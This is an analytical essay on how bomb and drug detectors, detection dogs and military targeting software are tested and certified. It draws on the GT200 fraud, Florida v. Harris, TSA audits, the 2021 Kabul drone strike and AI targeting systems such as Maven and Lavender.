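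In a blind test, the detector's operator doesn't know the answers. If the test is only single-blind, a colleague who knows them may give them away with a glance. In a double-blind test, nobody near the operator knows them. These precautions matter most when a person holds the detector or interprets its signal. X-ray software isn't influenced by a tester's expression, but its developers can still spoil a test if they have seen the test bags beforehand.

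### A device that worked when the operator knew the answer

The GT200 was a handheld box with a swinging antenna that supposedly pointed at explosives or drugs. Its British maker, Global Technical, claimed a range of up to five kilometres. The Mexican government bought more than 940 of them, mostly for the army, at roughly $22,000 to $45,000 each. In 2011 a Mexican judge ordered a test during the trial of a man accused of drug dealing. Mochán and Ramírez-Solís ran the test and describe it in *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector* (2013).

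As their sample, the two physicists used the evidence from the case, which consisted of 1,663 stimulant capsules and four bullets that soldiers had supposedly detected in the man's house from outside. Eight identical boxes stood about six metres apart in an abandoned ballroom. For each of 20 runs, a soldier and a physicist tossed a coin three times to pick a box, put the sample inside and left. A second soldier and the other physicist, who had been waiting in another room, then came in by a different door and searched with the GT200.

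In 20 blind runs, the operators found the sample 3 times, and guessing would average 2.5. Before those runs, one of them had searched four times for a sample that he had watched a colleague hide, and the antenna pointed to the right box every time, a result that guessing would produce about once in 4,100 such tests.

The open searches ruled out most of the soldiers' excuses, which included medicines in neighbouring houses, an envelope that smelled of marijuana, and the stairs up to the ballroom. The GT200 had just succeeded in the same room with the same boxes, and the soldiers had signed a statement that the conditions were suitable. The important change was that the operator no longer knew the answer. Mochán and Ramírez-Solís conclude that operators steer the antenna towards where they expect to find something, perhaps without realising it.

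Thailand had tested the GT200 a year earlier. Reuters' *THAILAND* reports that testers put explosives in one of four boxes 20 times, and the device picked the right box four times. *Product Alert MOLE Programmable Detection System*, a notice from the US Justice Department's research agency, NIJ, reports that Sandia National Laboratories tested the MOLE, an earlier device from the same company, in 2002. NIJ's *Double-Blind Field Evaluation of the MOLE Programmable Detection System* reports that the MOLE was correct 6 times in 20.

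| Test | Correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MOLE, United States, 2002 | 6 of 20 | 5 |
| GT200, Thailand, 2010 | 4 of 20 | 5 |
| GT200, Mexico, 2011, operator does not know the box | 3 of 20 | 2.5 |
| GT200, Mexico, 2011, operator knows the box | 4 of 4 | 0.5 |

Twenty trials were enough because the company claimed so much. Three finds in 20 could come from a device with a true success rate of up to about one in three, but a device that was right even half the time would almost never do so badly. The test in Thailand does not show that the GT200 was worse than guessing, although an official of Human Rights Watch said it did worse than "a roll of the dice". Somebody guessing would get four or fewer right in about 41% of such tests.

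### Why people believed in it

Thai soldiers had reasons to trust the GT200, which was credited with finding explosives many times in the country's far south, according to Thai PBS World's *GT200*. Soldiers presumably used it where they already suspected something, and then searched. One of the Mexican operators said the manual recommended also using a trained dog or a thorough hand search, and either could have made the finds credited to the GT200. Nobody counted the bombs it missed until late 2009, when it failed to detect a car bomb that killed one person.

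The errors did harm while they lasted. Human Rights Watch's *Thailand* (2010) cites civil rights lawyers who said that about 10% of suspected insurgents arrested since 2007 were arrested because of a GT200 reading. The armed forces said they would keep using the device even after it failed the test.

James McCormick sold a similar fake, the ADE 651. BBC's *Fake bomb detector seller James McCormick jailed* says he modelled it on a novelty golf ball finder. Hone, the judge who sentenced him to ten years in prison, set out the facts in *R -v- James McCormick* (2013). McCormick sold more than 7,000 devices, many of them to Iraq, for $2,500 to $30,000 each. They cost less than $50 each to make and detected explosives "no better than random chance". Hone accepted that nobody could tie a particular death to the device, but found that the fraud had in all probability contributed to deaths and injuries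 by making people feel safe. Gary Bolton, who made the GT200, was sentenced to seven years (TRAFFIC's *Ivory "detector" fraudster sentenced to 7 years in jail* (2013)).

Understanding could have exposed these frauds too. Bolton's devices were empty boxes with handles and antennae, which anyone could have discovered by opening one. Mochán had also examined the operators' theory that static electricity from their bodies powered the device, and found it incompatible with physics. Even so, he told the court that only a double-blind test could give certainty. The nonsensical theory was a good reason to doubt the device, but showing that it worked would have required a test even if the theory had been sensible.

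### A detector nobody can question

Detection dogs can find drugs and explosives by smell, but they can't tell anyone what they noticed, so their handlers have to interpret their behaviour. *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) tested whether the handler's expectations affect the result.

Researchers took 18 certified teams of dogs and handlers to a church that was unlikely ever to have held drugs or explosives. Each team searched four rooms twice. The researchers told handlers that each room might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper marked the location of a scent in two of the rooms (UC Davis, 2011). None of the rooms contained a target scent, but some contained hidden sausage and tennis balls to tempt the dogs.

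Handlers reported 225 alerts in these 144 searches, all of them wrong. In the rooms with paper, the alerts clustered at the marked spots, and the paper influenced where handlers reported alerts more than the sausage did. But Lit and colleagues recorded only the handlers' reports. A dog may have picked up a cue from its handler and alerted, or the handler may have mistaken sniffing for an alert. A police officer searching a car would make the same mistake either way, but trainers would need to know the cause to correct it. The experiment also could not measure how often the teams find real drugs, because none were present.

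DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, got a more reassuring result. Their 20 professional and 39 amateur teams searched two rooms with one hidden scent each and a third with none. The researchers told half the handlers how many scents there were, and this made no difference to the number of false alerts. In a second experiment, accuracy was similar whether or not somebody who knew the answer was watching.

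This result does not cancel the earlier finding, because DeChant and colleagues did not deceive anyone about a particular spot, and handlers in both groups gave similar answers about whether they had expected a scent in the third room. If the information did not change what handlers believed, the experiment could hardly show what effect their beliefs have. The comparison of single-blind and double-blind searches also included only 14 professional teams, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

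The professional teams were far from perfect. They found the scent 50% of the time in one room and 65% in the other, and 40% of them called a false alert in the empty room. Their success rates were still much better than guessing, because a room has many places to hide a small tin.

### What the Supreme Court accepted as proof

In *Florida v. Harris* (2013, reproduced on FindLaw), the US Supreme Court decided when police can rely on a drug-detection dog's alert to justify a search. During a traffic stop, a German shepherd called Aldo had alerted at the door of Clayton Harris's truck. The officer, William Wheetley, found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but he found ingredients for making methamphetamine. Wheetley later stopped Harris again and Aldo alerted again, but the search found nothing of interest.

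Florida's highest court ruled that the police must produce records of how a drug-detection dog performed in the field, including its false alerts. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that field records are a poor measure, because an officer does not search a car when the dog stays quiet and so never learns what it missed. The records may also count correct alerts as false, since a dog can smell drugs that somebody has already removed. She considered controlled tests a better measure because the people who set them up know where the drugs are. If a genuine organisation has certified the dog after such a test, a court may presume that its alert justifies a search, unless the defendant produces evidence to the contrary.

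This is a legal version of the view that tested accuracy is enough, and Kagan's point about missed drugs is right. But on this view, the quality of the test matters a great deal. Wheetley trained with Aldo for four hours a week, and in the logs, Aldo always found the drugs. According to the opinion, Wheetley hid them himself. If he then led Aldo through the search, he knew the answers, as the GT200's operator did when he scored four out of four. Harris's lawyers complained about the lack of blind testing only after the case reached the Supreme Court, which refused to consider an argument they had not made at trial.

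UNC School of Government's *Alert by a Trained or Certified Drug Dog Normally Provides Probable Cause*, a commentary on the ruling, notes that nobody appears to regulate or standardise the testing of drug dogs. Certificates can therefore mean very different things. Field records would also have shown the court how often the dog's alerts were right in practice, which a controlled test cannot. Suppose a dog finds 95% of drugs and wrongly alerts to 10% of clean cars. If one car in 20 contains drugs, only a third of its alerts are right, and if one in 200 does, fewer than one in 20 are. A controlled test measures the dog's detection and false alert rates, but not the share of cars that contain drugs.

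Under the ruling, defendants can still challenge the evidence by questioning the officer, calling their own experts, or arguing that the test was too easy or that the officer cued the dog. A passenger stopped by an airport scanner has no comparable chance to examine the scanner's test results.

### How many trials are enough

A few trials can expose a fake detector, but it takes many to show that a detector is very good. If a detector finds 99% of bombs, its chance of finding *n* in a row is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 299. A worse detector would therefore get through 299 trials without a miss less than one time in 20. If a detector does so, testers can say with 95% confidence that it finds at least 99% of bombs like those in the test.

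| Detection rate to be shown, at 95% confidence | Trials needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

If the detector misses once, the number of trials needed rises from 299 to 473. Twenty trials were enough to expose the GT200, but a perfect score in 20 trials shows only that a detector finds at least 86% of what the testers hid. Even a detector that finds 99.5% of bombs would miss at least one in 299 trials more than three times out of four, and its maker could fairly blame bad luck.

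The same reasoning applies to false alarms. If attackers are as rare as one in ten million, a detector needs an equally low false-alarm rate. To show that with 95% confidence, testers would have to screen about 30 million harmless people without an alarm. US air traffic is about 2.8 million passengers a day, according to the GAO's 2019 audit, so a detector at every checkpoint could screen 30 million people in about eleven days, while an army testing a scanner on a road that carries 1,000 cars a day would need 82 years.

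Detection is harder to measure than false alarms because testers have to supply the explosives. The trials must also vary in the ways that affect detection. Detecting the same buried device on 299 passes is weak evidence that a detector would find other devices, and success with one explosive is weak evidence of success with another. According to the GAO, TSA drew up a list in 2016 of more than 300 explosive materials that attackers were most likely to use. Showing 99% detection for each of 300 materials separately would take almost 90,000 trials without a miss, even without varying the bag, the scanner or the weather.

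### What the trials leave out

The arithmetic holds only if future threats resemble the ones in the test, and nobody can randomly sample bombs that have not been invented yet. Official standards also lag behind. For the detection standards that the GAO examined, TSA took two to seven years to get from an approved standard to airport equipment that met it.

A detector's average score in testing can overstate how well it works against an attacker who chooses what to use. Suppose a detector finds every example of nine kinds of bomb and none of a tenth. If testers use all ten kinds equally often, it scores 90%, but an attacker who has discovered the weakness will use the tenth kind every time, and the detection rate will be zero. More trials of the same sort would measure the 90% more precisely, but it still wouldn't predict how the detector performs against that attacker. Testers can do better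 by looking for the worst case, as an attacker would, but they can only report the weaknesses they think of.

A detector that has performed well can do worse when conditions change, even if nobody is trying to cheat it. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, an experiment with nine detection dogs, the dogs found less when they worked with a different handler, and three found nothing. One handler interviewed for *Insights from the field* contrasted a dog with a gun, which fires the same way whoever holds it. Certifying the dog alone would therefore be of little use, and it makes more sense to certify the dog and handler as a team.

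A detector can also pass a test for the wrong reason. *Working Dogs*, an editorial introducing a collection of research, describes how a team led by Guest investigated a sudden drop in the performance of dogs that sniffed urine samples for disease. Somebody had put a test strip in some samples but not others, and the difference had been helping the dogs in training. A double-blind test would not have caught this if the laboratory had prepared the test samples in the same way. The researchers found the problem by asking what the dogs might be smelling, which required them to understand how the samples might differ but not how a dog's nose works.

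Blind testing can establish that a detector works without anyone understanding it, but only for threats and conditions like those in the test. Heller's certifiers would have to know enough about the detector to judge which threats and conditions count as similar.

### Approving software to work unwatched

The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of national aviation authorities, runs a common testing programme for security equipment. ECAC (2026) lists two approved systems that automatically detect prohibited items in CT images of cabin bags, a job that people used to do. ECAC notified the first, from the Israeli company SeeTrue, on 7 January 2026, and the second, from Smiths Detection, on 10 April.

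Passenger Terminal Today reports that the Smiths system is approved for alarm-only viewing, in which staff see an image only if the machine has flagged the bag. SeeTrue (2026) says its certification allows the same when its software runs alongside the scanners' own certified explosives detection. Both companies already had approval from the Netherlands, and Smiths also had approval from Germany.

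The approvals are narrow. Each names particular scanner models, the software version, the operating procedure and even the part numbers of the trays, three for SeeTrue and six for Smiths. The trays are presumably listed because they appear in the image along with the bag. When Smiths changed its configuration, the programme's managers had to agree that the change did not affect detection. Specifying the conditions this closely is a practical answer to the philosophers' worry about which conditions a reliability figure covers.

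The list includes no detection or false-alarm rates. SeeTrue claims that airports using its software this way have seen immediate gains in speed, but speed doesn't show how many weapons the software finds. Outsiders know that both systems met "Standard 1" but not how demanding it is.

Alarm-only viewing makes the certificate more important, because the software's misses are final unless some other check catches them. The airport also loses a way to notice problems. It could recover part of that ability by having people view a random sample of the bags the software cleared. They would find few real weapons, but over time they would see whether the miss rate was rising.

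### After the scanner leaves the laboratory

A certificate covers only the machine the laboratory tested, as it performed at the time. The GAO found in 2019 that TSA had no process for ensuring that scanners still met their detection requirements in airports. Officials relied on the original certification and on regular calibration by staff, but calibration shows only that a machine is minimally operational. A baggage scanner can display a test object of known density correctly even though its ability to detect explosives has declined.

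This had already happened with other equipment. In 2015 and 2016, DHS took a sample of explosives trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners from airports back to the laboratory and found that some no longer met the requirements. TSA blamed poor maintenance and tightened its procedures. It did not test the machines in airports afterwards, so it could not tell how well the new procedures had worked.

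TSA has since adopted a policy of reviewing each technology every two or three years, and the GAO told Congress that TSA had begun these reviews by October 2023. The GAO was satisfied with the policy but, as of February 2026, not with how TSA had carried it out. TSA said that month that it had new test plans and would send the results. The GAO still lists its recommendation on carrying out the policy as only partly addressed.

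The delay is understandable because TSA cannot test scanners in airports with live explosives, or even with harmless substitutes for them. Instead, it tests the scanner's components, for example by measuring image sharpness, and infers from the results how well the whole machine would detect a bomb. That inference is only as good as people's understanding of how image quality affects detection. People therefore need some understanding of a detector when they cannot test it directly.

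GAO's *Air Cargo Security* (2021) shows that confidence in a detector can rest on a test that nobody has independently validated. TSA was assessing a CT scanner for air cargo and checked its image quality with the manufacturer's test kit. Nobody had independently confirmed that the kit would reveal every way the scanner might deteriorate. TSA officials said they had not validated the kit because a government laboratory had certified its performance, but officials at the laboratory said they do not certify test kits.

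### Covert tests and who may read the results

Undercover testers avoid this problem by carrying simulated weapons or explosives through a working checkpoint. They test the machine, the officers and the procedures together, without the officers' knowledge. Their findings are useful to an attacker, though, so somebody has to decide who may see them.

DHS inspector general Joseph Cuffari ran such an audit of US airports and issued the final report on 1 November 2025. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the audit raised serious concerns about vulnerabilities in screening. The department classified a key finding as top secret and limited access to 13 people, including three members of Congress and seven department employees. TSA's leaders, who would have to fix the problem, were not on the list. Cuffari repeatedly asked the department to lift the restriction and got no answer.

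Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, testified that the department had carried out all of the report's recommendations. Cuffari, the inspector general, wrote on 4 March 2026 that his office had received no evidence of this. Federal rules require an agency to say within 90 days whether it accepts an audit's findings and what it will do about them. According to CBS News, the department had still not done so in late March. The department may have fixed the problems, as Noem said, but the inspector general, whose job is to check, could not confirm it.

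There is a strong case for keeping some of this secret. Publishing a detector's blind spot would let attackers plan around it instead of guessing, and the people at risk are passengers who cannot protect themselves. Testers also need to keep the test items from manufacturers, who might otherwise build a machine that passes the test but detects little else. These arguments support withholding what a detector misses and how the testers fooled it. They are much weaker grounds for withholding the number of trials, whether the operators knew the answers, who paid for the test, or whether anyone has dealt with the findings. The GAO's cargo report is a public version of a sensitive one, with the dangerous details removed, and readers can still learn from it that nobody had validated the test kit.

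Whether to publish an overall detection rate is harder to decide. The rate might encourage attackers if it is low or deter them if it is high. Without it, the public cannot weigh the searches and delays against the protection they provide. A reasonable compromise is to give the full results to independent experts with security clearance and let them state publicly whether the equipment meets its standard. This works only if the experts have no stake in the answer. The FTC alleged that such independence was missing from a test that Evolv had helped to design and advertised as independent. The people who maintain and operate the machines also need the results.

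Secrecy is most dangerous when the detector does not work at all. Before the trial in Mexico, a former president of the country's Academy of Sciences offered to supervise a scientific test of the GT200. The army refused, saying it had to respect the terms of its contract for the devices. Mochán and Ramírez-Solís got their test only because a judge ordered the army to take part, and they kept the result private for about a year because the trial was still going on. The public learned of the result when a newspaper obtained the main findings.

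## Inferring a hidden bomb in war

On 29 August 2021, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul. American officers believed the car held a bomb meant for the city's airport. It almost certainly held water containers, and the missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Airport screeners who doubt an alarm can open the bag, but the United States had no troops in Kabul beyond the airfield, so nobody could stop the car, question the driver or look in the boot.

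People drew this inference. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a summary of an inquiry by the Air Force's inspector general, attributes the mistake mainly to how those people interpreted intelligence reports and the movements of the car and its passengers. Armies now use software for some of this work, so it matters which of the mistakes better technology could have prevented.

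### Eight hours over Kabul

Three days earlier, a bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. US forces were still evacuating people and expected another attack. General Frank McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, described what happened next in a press briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, his officers received more than 60 pieces of intelligence, some conflicting, about imminent threats. One recurring detail was that the attackers would use a white Corolla. The officers also suspected that planners from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, were using a particular compound, and monitored it with as many as six drones.

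At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped there, and the drones followed it for the rest of the day. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old engineer at the American aid group Nutrition and Education International. *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* reports that the people tracking him did not know who he was. Late that morning, he and his passengers unloaded bags and jugs at the aid group's office. At about that time, US forces received intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon several men loaded the boot. At 4:51 p.m. the car backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the closest it had been all day, and the missile hit it two minutes later.

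| What the officers saw | How they read it | What it probably was |
|---|---|---|
| A man at the compound handed over a computer bag | The bomber on 26 August had used one | A laptop bag from Ahmadi's boss |
| Men carefully loaded containers into the boot | Explosives | Water for his family |
| A man approached the parked car | A fellow plotter | Ahmadi's cousin, a former contractor for the US military |
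| A large fireball followed the strike | Explosives in the car | A propane tank behind the car |

The fireball convinced officials that they had been right. The next day, Major General Hank Taylor told reporters that there had been "significant secondary explosions" (CNN, 2021). On 1 September General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, called it "a reasonable conclusion" that the car had contained explosives. He also said that at least one of the dead was an ISIS facilitator (Department of Defense, *Secretary of Defense Austin and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*).

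Two newspapers then checked what nobody had been able to check beforehand. Michigan Public's *Reports* (2021), an NPR story, summarises their findings. *The New York Times* obtained security camera footage of the containers and found a guard who had filled them with water. Its reporters saw no sign of a second explosion in the courtyard, where the walls were standing and the plants alive. Experts told *The Washington Post* that the missile had caused most of the damage, and two of them thought that any second blast was probably burning fuel vapour.

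On 17 September McKenzie called the strike a mistake and apologised. His investigators could not rule out a small amount of explosive, but considered the propane tank the most likely cause of the fireball. The inspector general later concluded that the car and its contents had posed no risk to US forces.

### How errands came to look like a plot

The inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. He blamed execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, he says that the intelligence itself was probably sound, but the inference that it referred to "that house and that car" was wrong.

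Accounts conflict on whether the military had identified the right house. McKenzie said that ISIS-K launched rockets from the compound less than 24 hours after the strike, which would support the original suspicion. But Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* cites later reporting in *The New York Times* that the military still did not know where the building linked to ISIS was. The car was a Corolla, the most common vehicle in Afghanistan.

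Some invented numbers show how weak clues can mislead people. Suppose the odds that the car was part of a bomb plot were 1 to 1,000 when it left the compound. The officers then see four independent clues, each twice as likely from a bomber as from somebody running errands. Together the clues multiply the odds by 16, so the chance of a plot is still below 2%. If the officers treat each clue as ten times as likely from a bomber, they arrive at odds of 10 to 1, or 91%. This requires exaggerating each clue by only a factor of five, and the officers may feel more careful the longer they watch.

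The clues weren't independent either. Once the officers thought the containers held explosives, careful loading looked like further evidence. An official told an earlier military investigation that the driver had loaded the car "gingerly", according to Airwars (2023), a group that tracks civilian casualties. A man might also load full water containers carefully. Eight hours of video of almost anyone in a busy city will include bags, passengers and unexplained stops.

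### What better technology could have changed

A sensor that could detect explosives inside a closed car would have addressed the central mistake. Building one for a drone would be very hard because existing detectors work at close range. Baggage scanners surround the bag, and road radar passes just above the ground. Even a working sensor might not have saved Ahmadi. If it caught 90% of bombs, wrongly flagged 10% of harmless cars, and raised no alarm, officers who were already 91% sure the car held a bomb should still have thought a bomb slightly more likely than not. The sensor would have helped only if they had first judged the other clues sensibly.

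Software could have helped more with detecting the children. Said found evidence of a child in footage from two minutes before the launch, and according to Just Security, he told *The New York Times* that two children and four adults were visible nine seconds before it. He insisted the evidence was easy to miss in real time, and the military's investigation found that trees and an overhang had blocked part of the view. A program that searched every frame for small figures might have detected the children, and an officer could have checked its alert by looking at the image.

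Other mistakes could have been avoided without a new sensor. The officers did not know that one of Ahmadi's stops was an aid group's office, which a map of such offices could have shown them. Lillis and colleagues report that the CIA warned of civilians in the area, possibly including children in the car, when the missile was already in the air. Faster communication might have helped more than a better camera, because the CIA analysts were not in the same place as the strike team, and the team's own support staff could send it extra information only by secure chat.

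Sharper images prevent some mistakes. Airwars describes a strike in Ramadi, Iraq, in 2015, in which US-led forces saw a man dragging "an unknown heavy object". When reviewers later watched the video on a 62-inch screen, they realised that the object was a person, and the strike had killed a child. But in Raqqa, Syria, the following year, coalition forces watched a building for six hours, wrongly concluded that the people there were carrying weapons, and killed at least seven civilians.

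No camera or explosives detector could have shown whom the intelligence was about or what Ahmadi intended. Even after the newspapers published their findings, a senior US official told NPR that the car had been a legitimate target and that the only uncertainty was whether the driver had been forced to take part. That would have been a fair question if there had been a bomb in the boot, but finding the bomb would not have shown whether he was acting willingly.

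### Software that recommends targets

Project Maven, which the US military started in 2017 as software for finding objects such as vehicles in drone footage, has grown into the Maven Smart System. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, says in an April 2026 paper that Maven improves accuracy and finds objects much faster than analysts can, and that people then decide what to do about those objects. But Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Software that is less accurate than soldiers can still be useful if it searches thousands of pictures that they don't have time to open.

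An analyst can check for a tank by looking at a picture, but Lavender, an Israeli system, assesses people. *Lavender* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, is based on interviews with six intelligence officers. They said that the system gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. It learned from data about known militants and looked for similar features in other people, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a militant or often changing phones. One source said that the training data had included civil defence workers.

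An officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could check 37,000 names in about five working weeks. This would catch the error if Lavender had marked a woman by mistake, but not if it had marked a man because he had a militant's old phone.

The officers also said that a manual check of several hundred names had found Lavender right about 90% of the time. This is a positive predictive value, so it is more useful to an attacker than a detection rate. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had no real connection to a militant group. But the checkers compared Lavender's output with other intelligence, which may have contained some of the same errors. Belonging to an armed group also doesn't mean that someone is carrying a bomb or preparing an attack.

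The Israeli army disputes this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently examine every target. Both descriptions could be partly true, because a database that ranks people can become a target list if its users are short of time. Records of how many names the analysts rejected, and how long they spent on each name, would help greatly to settle the dispute.

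### Speed, and the war with Iran

Software can also plan the attack. Breaking Defense (2025) reports on a US Air Force exercise in which staff took about 16 minutes to write three plans for striking a set of targets, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Some of the AI's plans were wrong, so somebody had to read them. If reading a plan properly takes a minute, checking all ten takes ten minutes, and most of the AI's 400-fold speed advantage per plan disappears.

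Commanders may be tempted to skip the reading. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* says that the Air Force's eventual goal is to hit 1,000 targets an hour with AI's help, or one every 3.6 seconds. The Air Force would need about 167 people reviewing at all times to give each target ten minutes of one person's attention, and 8,000 teams to watch each target for eight hours, as in Kabul.

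Accounts of AI in the 2026 war with Iran should separate what officials have put in writing from what journalists and critics have reported. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, published an AI strategy in January 2026, and its secretary, Pete Hegseth, has called for adopting AI at "wartime speed". These documents establish a policy of adopting AI quickly, but they don't show what any system did in Iran.

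The claims about the fighting come mostly from the press. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a *Washington Post* article from 4 March and other reporting that US forces used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, inside Maven during operations against Iran. Defence analysts said that automated targeting let the United States strike at a pace that people could not have sustained without it. This is little evidence of what the model inferred. Summarising intelligence reports is quite different from deciding that a building is a barracks, though a mistake in either could kill someone.

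The paper also says that the operations produced documented targeting errors, and that it is unclear whether analysts can assess what the software recommends. On 11 March a group of senators, including Chris Van Hollen and Tim Kaine, wrote to Hegseth to ask about the bombing of a school and other civilian casualties. Their letter does not establish what caused the bombing, and a mistaken strike in a campaign that uses AI may have nothing to do with AI. An out-of-date map can put a school on a target list, just as the lack of a map hid an aid office in Kabul. To blame the software for a particular strike, investigators would need to know what it recommended, what the analysts saw and whether they changed anything.

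Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the law to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds may be enough to stop an attack on something that is plainly an ambulance, but it is too short to find out what is in a car.

### A program that was confidently wrong

In a widely repeated story about military AI, a target recogniser was right about 25% of the time but 90% confident. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) carried the story in a December news round-up and credited Defense One. The original article, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official.

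According to Simpson, the experimental program did well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from a different sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and its accuracy fell to about 25%. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software.

It is unclear what the 25% measures. If the program only had to detect whether a missile was present, and half the pictures contained one, it did far worse than chance, and reversing its answers would have made it 75% accurate. More likely, it had to find or name each missile and managed about a quarter of them. Simpson also changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all at once, so his account does not show which change caused the trouble. His account is a general's summary of one test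 of an experimental program from 2021, and it is not evidence of how accurate current systems are.

A commander who believed the program's 90% confidence when its accuracy was 25% would have overestimated the odds that it was right by a factor of 27 (9 to 1 instead of 1 to 3). Missy Cummings, from whom Heller borrowed the idea of certifying weapons, calls such software "brittle" because it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. The usual remedy is more varied training data, but pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians.

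Simpson's testers discovered the problem because they knew where the missiles were. In a war, the analysts might have noticed it too, because a missile on a launcher is visible. If software had made the same mistake about an explosive in a closed boot, nobody looking at the pictures would have known.

### Why armies learn so little from their strikes

A missile destroys much of the evidence that could show whether the officers were right. What remains can be misleading, because petrol and cooking gas also explode. Just Security asks whether officers in other strikes have taken an exploding gas tank as proof that they had hit a bomb-maker.

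Suppose an army strikes 100 cars, ten of which contain bombs, and counts a large fireball as confirmation that a car held a bomb. If nine of the ten bombs produce a fireball, and so do 30% of the harmless cars, the army will record 36 correct strikes when the true number is ten. Anyone who trains or tests software on those records will repeat the error. Such records would have listed the Kabul strike as a success for nearly three weeks.

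The attacker usually also counts the civilian deaths. The Defense Department admits that its first reviews of the Kabul strike were hurried and got the facts wrong. Airwars has tracked at least 8,198 civilian deaths from US-led coalition actions in Iraq and Syria, and the coalition has admitted 1,437. The two use different methods, so the gap does not only reflect deaths the coalition missed. Neither figure measures how often the coalition misidentified targets, because some of these civilians died near correctly identified targets.

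Independent checks happen where reporters can reach the scene. *The New York Times* had worked in Kabul for years and could collect footage from security cameras along Ahmadi's route. Just Security points out that strikes in remote parts of Afghanistan, Yemen and Somalia have had no such scrutiny. The mistakes that become public are therefore a poor sample of all mistakes. Secrecy also hides mistakes, because reports on them can be classified. The inspector general's full report on Kabul and the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022) are both classified. The public can read 66 partly redacted pages of the first military investigation because *The New York Times* obtained them under freedom of information law.

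Missed threats are harder still to count. If officers watch a car and decide it is harmless, they seldom learn whether they were right unless it explodes. A journalist asked McKenzie whether a different white Corolla had been the dangerous one. He could say only that the intelligence about the car they struck was wrong. No such car attacked the airport, but that could be because the Americans had closed the gates, an earlier strike had killed a planner, or there was never a second Corolla.

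An army could still measure part of its error rate. When its troops can reach a road safely, they could stop and search a random sample of the cars that analysts or software had marked as dangerous, and a few of those marked as harmless. Before a strike, officers could write down what they expect to find and what would prove them wrong, and people outside the unit could then assess the result. The searches would cover only places where soldiers can operate, and cars there may differ from cars elsewhere, but the army would learn whether some of its alarms were correct.

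### The cost of waiting

Waiting for proof can also get people killed. The attack at the airport's Abbey Gate on 26 August, which U.S. Central Command later investigated, came despite numerous warnings. McKenzie argued that a car three kilometres away could have reached the airport very quickly, and that his officers did not have several days to study the driver's habits. He added that other attacks had been thwarted, but that people hear only about the failures.

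He has a point, and simple arithmetic seems to support it. Suppose a bomb at the airport would have killed 183 people, as many as died on 26 August, and the strike would kill ten whether or not there was a bomb. Then a chance of just over 5% that there was a bomb would be enough for the strike to save more lives than it took, on average. Some officers might accept those odds, even though they would be wrong in almost 19 strikes out of 20.

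But the Americans had already closed the airport gates, so a car bomb would probably have killed fewer people. If it would have killed 20, the chance of a bomb would have to be above one in two. The calculation also leaves out the legal duty to verify a target and assumes that the chance is known. The officers in Kabul reported only two men at the scene and believed they were "reasonably certain" of the threat, so they were not knowingly acting on a small chance. Their rules required reasonable certainty, while the rules for many other US strikes required "near certainty".

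How long the officers could wait before striking depended on where the car was. It was parked in a courtyard, four and a half minutes from the airport at 40 kilometres an hour. They struck while it was parked to reduce the danger to civilians, which was a sensible reason to prefer that moment to one in traffic. But the parked car also gave them a little time, and the CIA's warning about children would come within seconds.

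## Reconstructing a wrong inference and deciding who answers for it

The inspector general who examined the Kabul strike could ask people what they had seen and why they thought the car held a bomb. If software raises the alarm and soldiers find only cement in the wreck, an investigator cannot question the software and has to work out from records whether somebody made a mistake or the car was one of the expected false alarms.

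### What an investigator needs

Suppose a scanner at a roadblock gives an approaching car a score of 0.83. The threshold is 0.80, so the scanner raises an alarm, and the soldiers destroy the car.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Whether the software gives the same score again, and whether other software disagrees | Why the signal resembled a bomb's |
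| Software version | Whether an update changed the result | Why either version gave its score |
| Score and threshold | How narrowly the car set off the alarm | How much the score was worth |
| What the operator saw and did | Whether a warning reached the screen, and how long the operator had to read it | What the operator believed |
| Result of a search | Whether the alarm was right | Whether it was reasonable to act on it |

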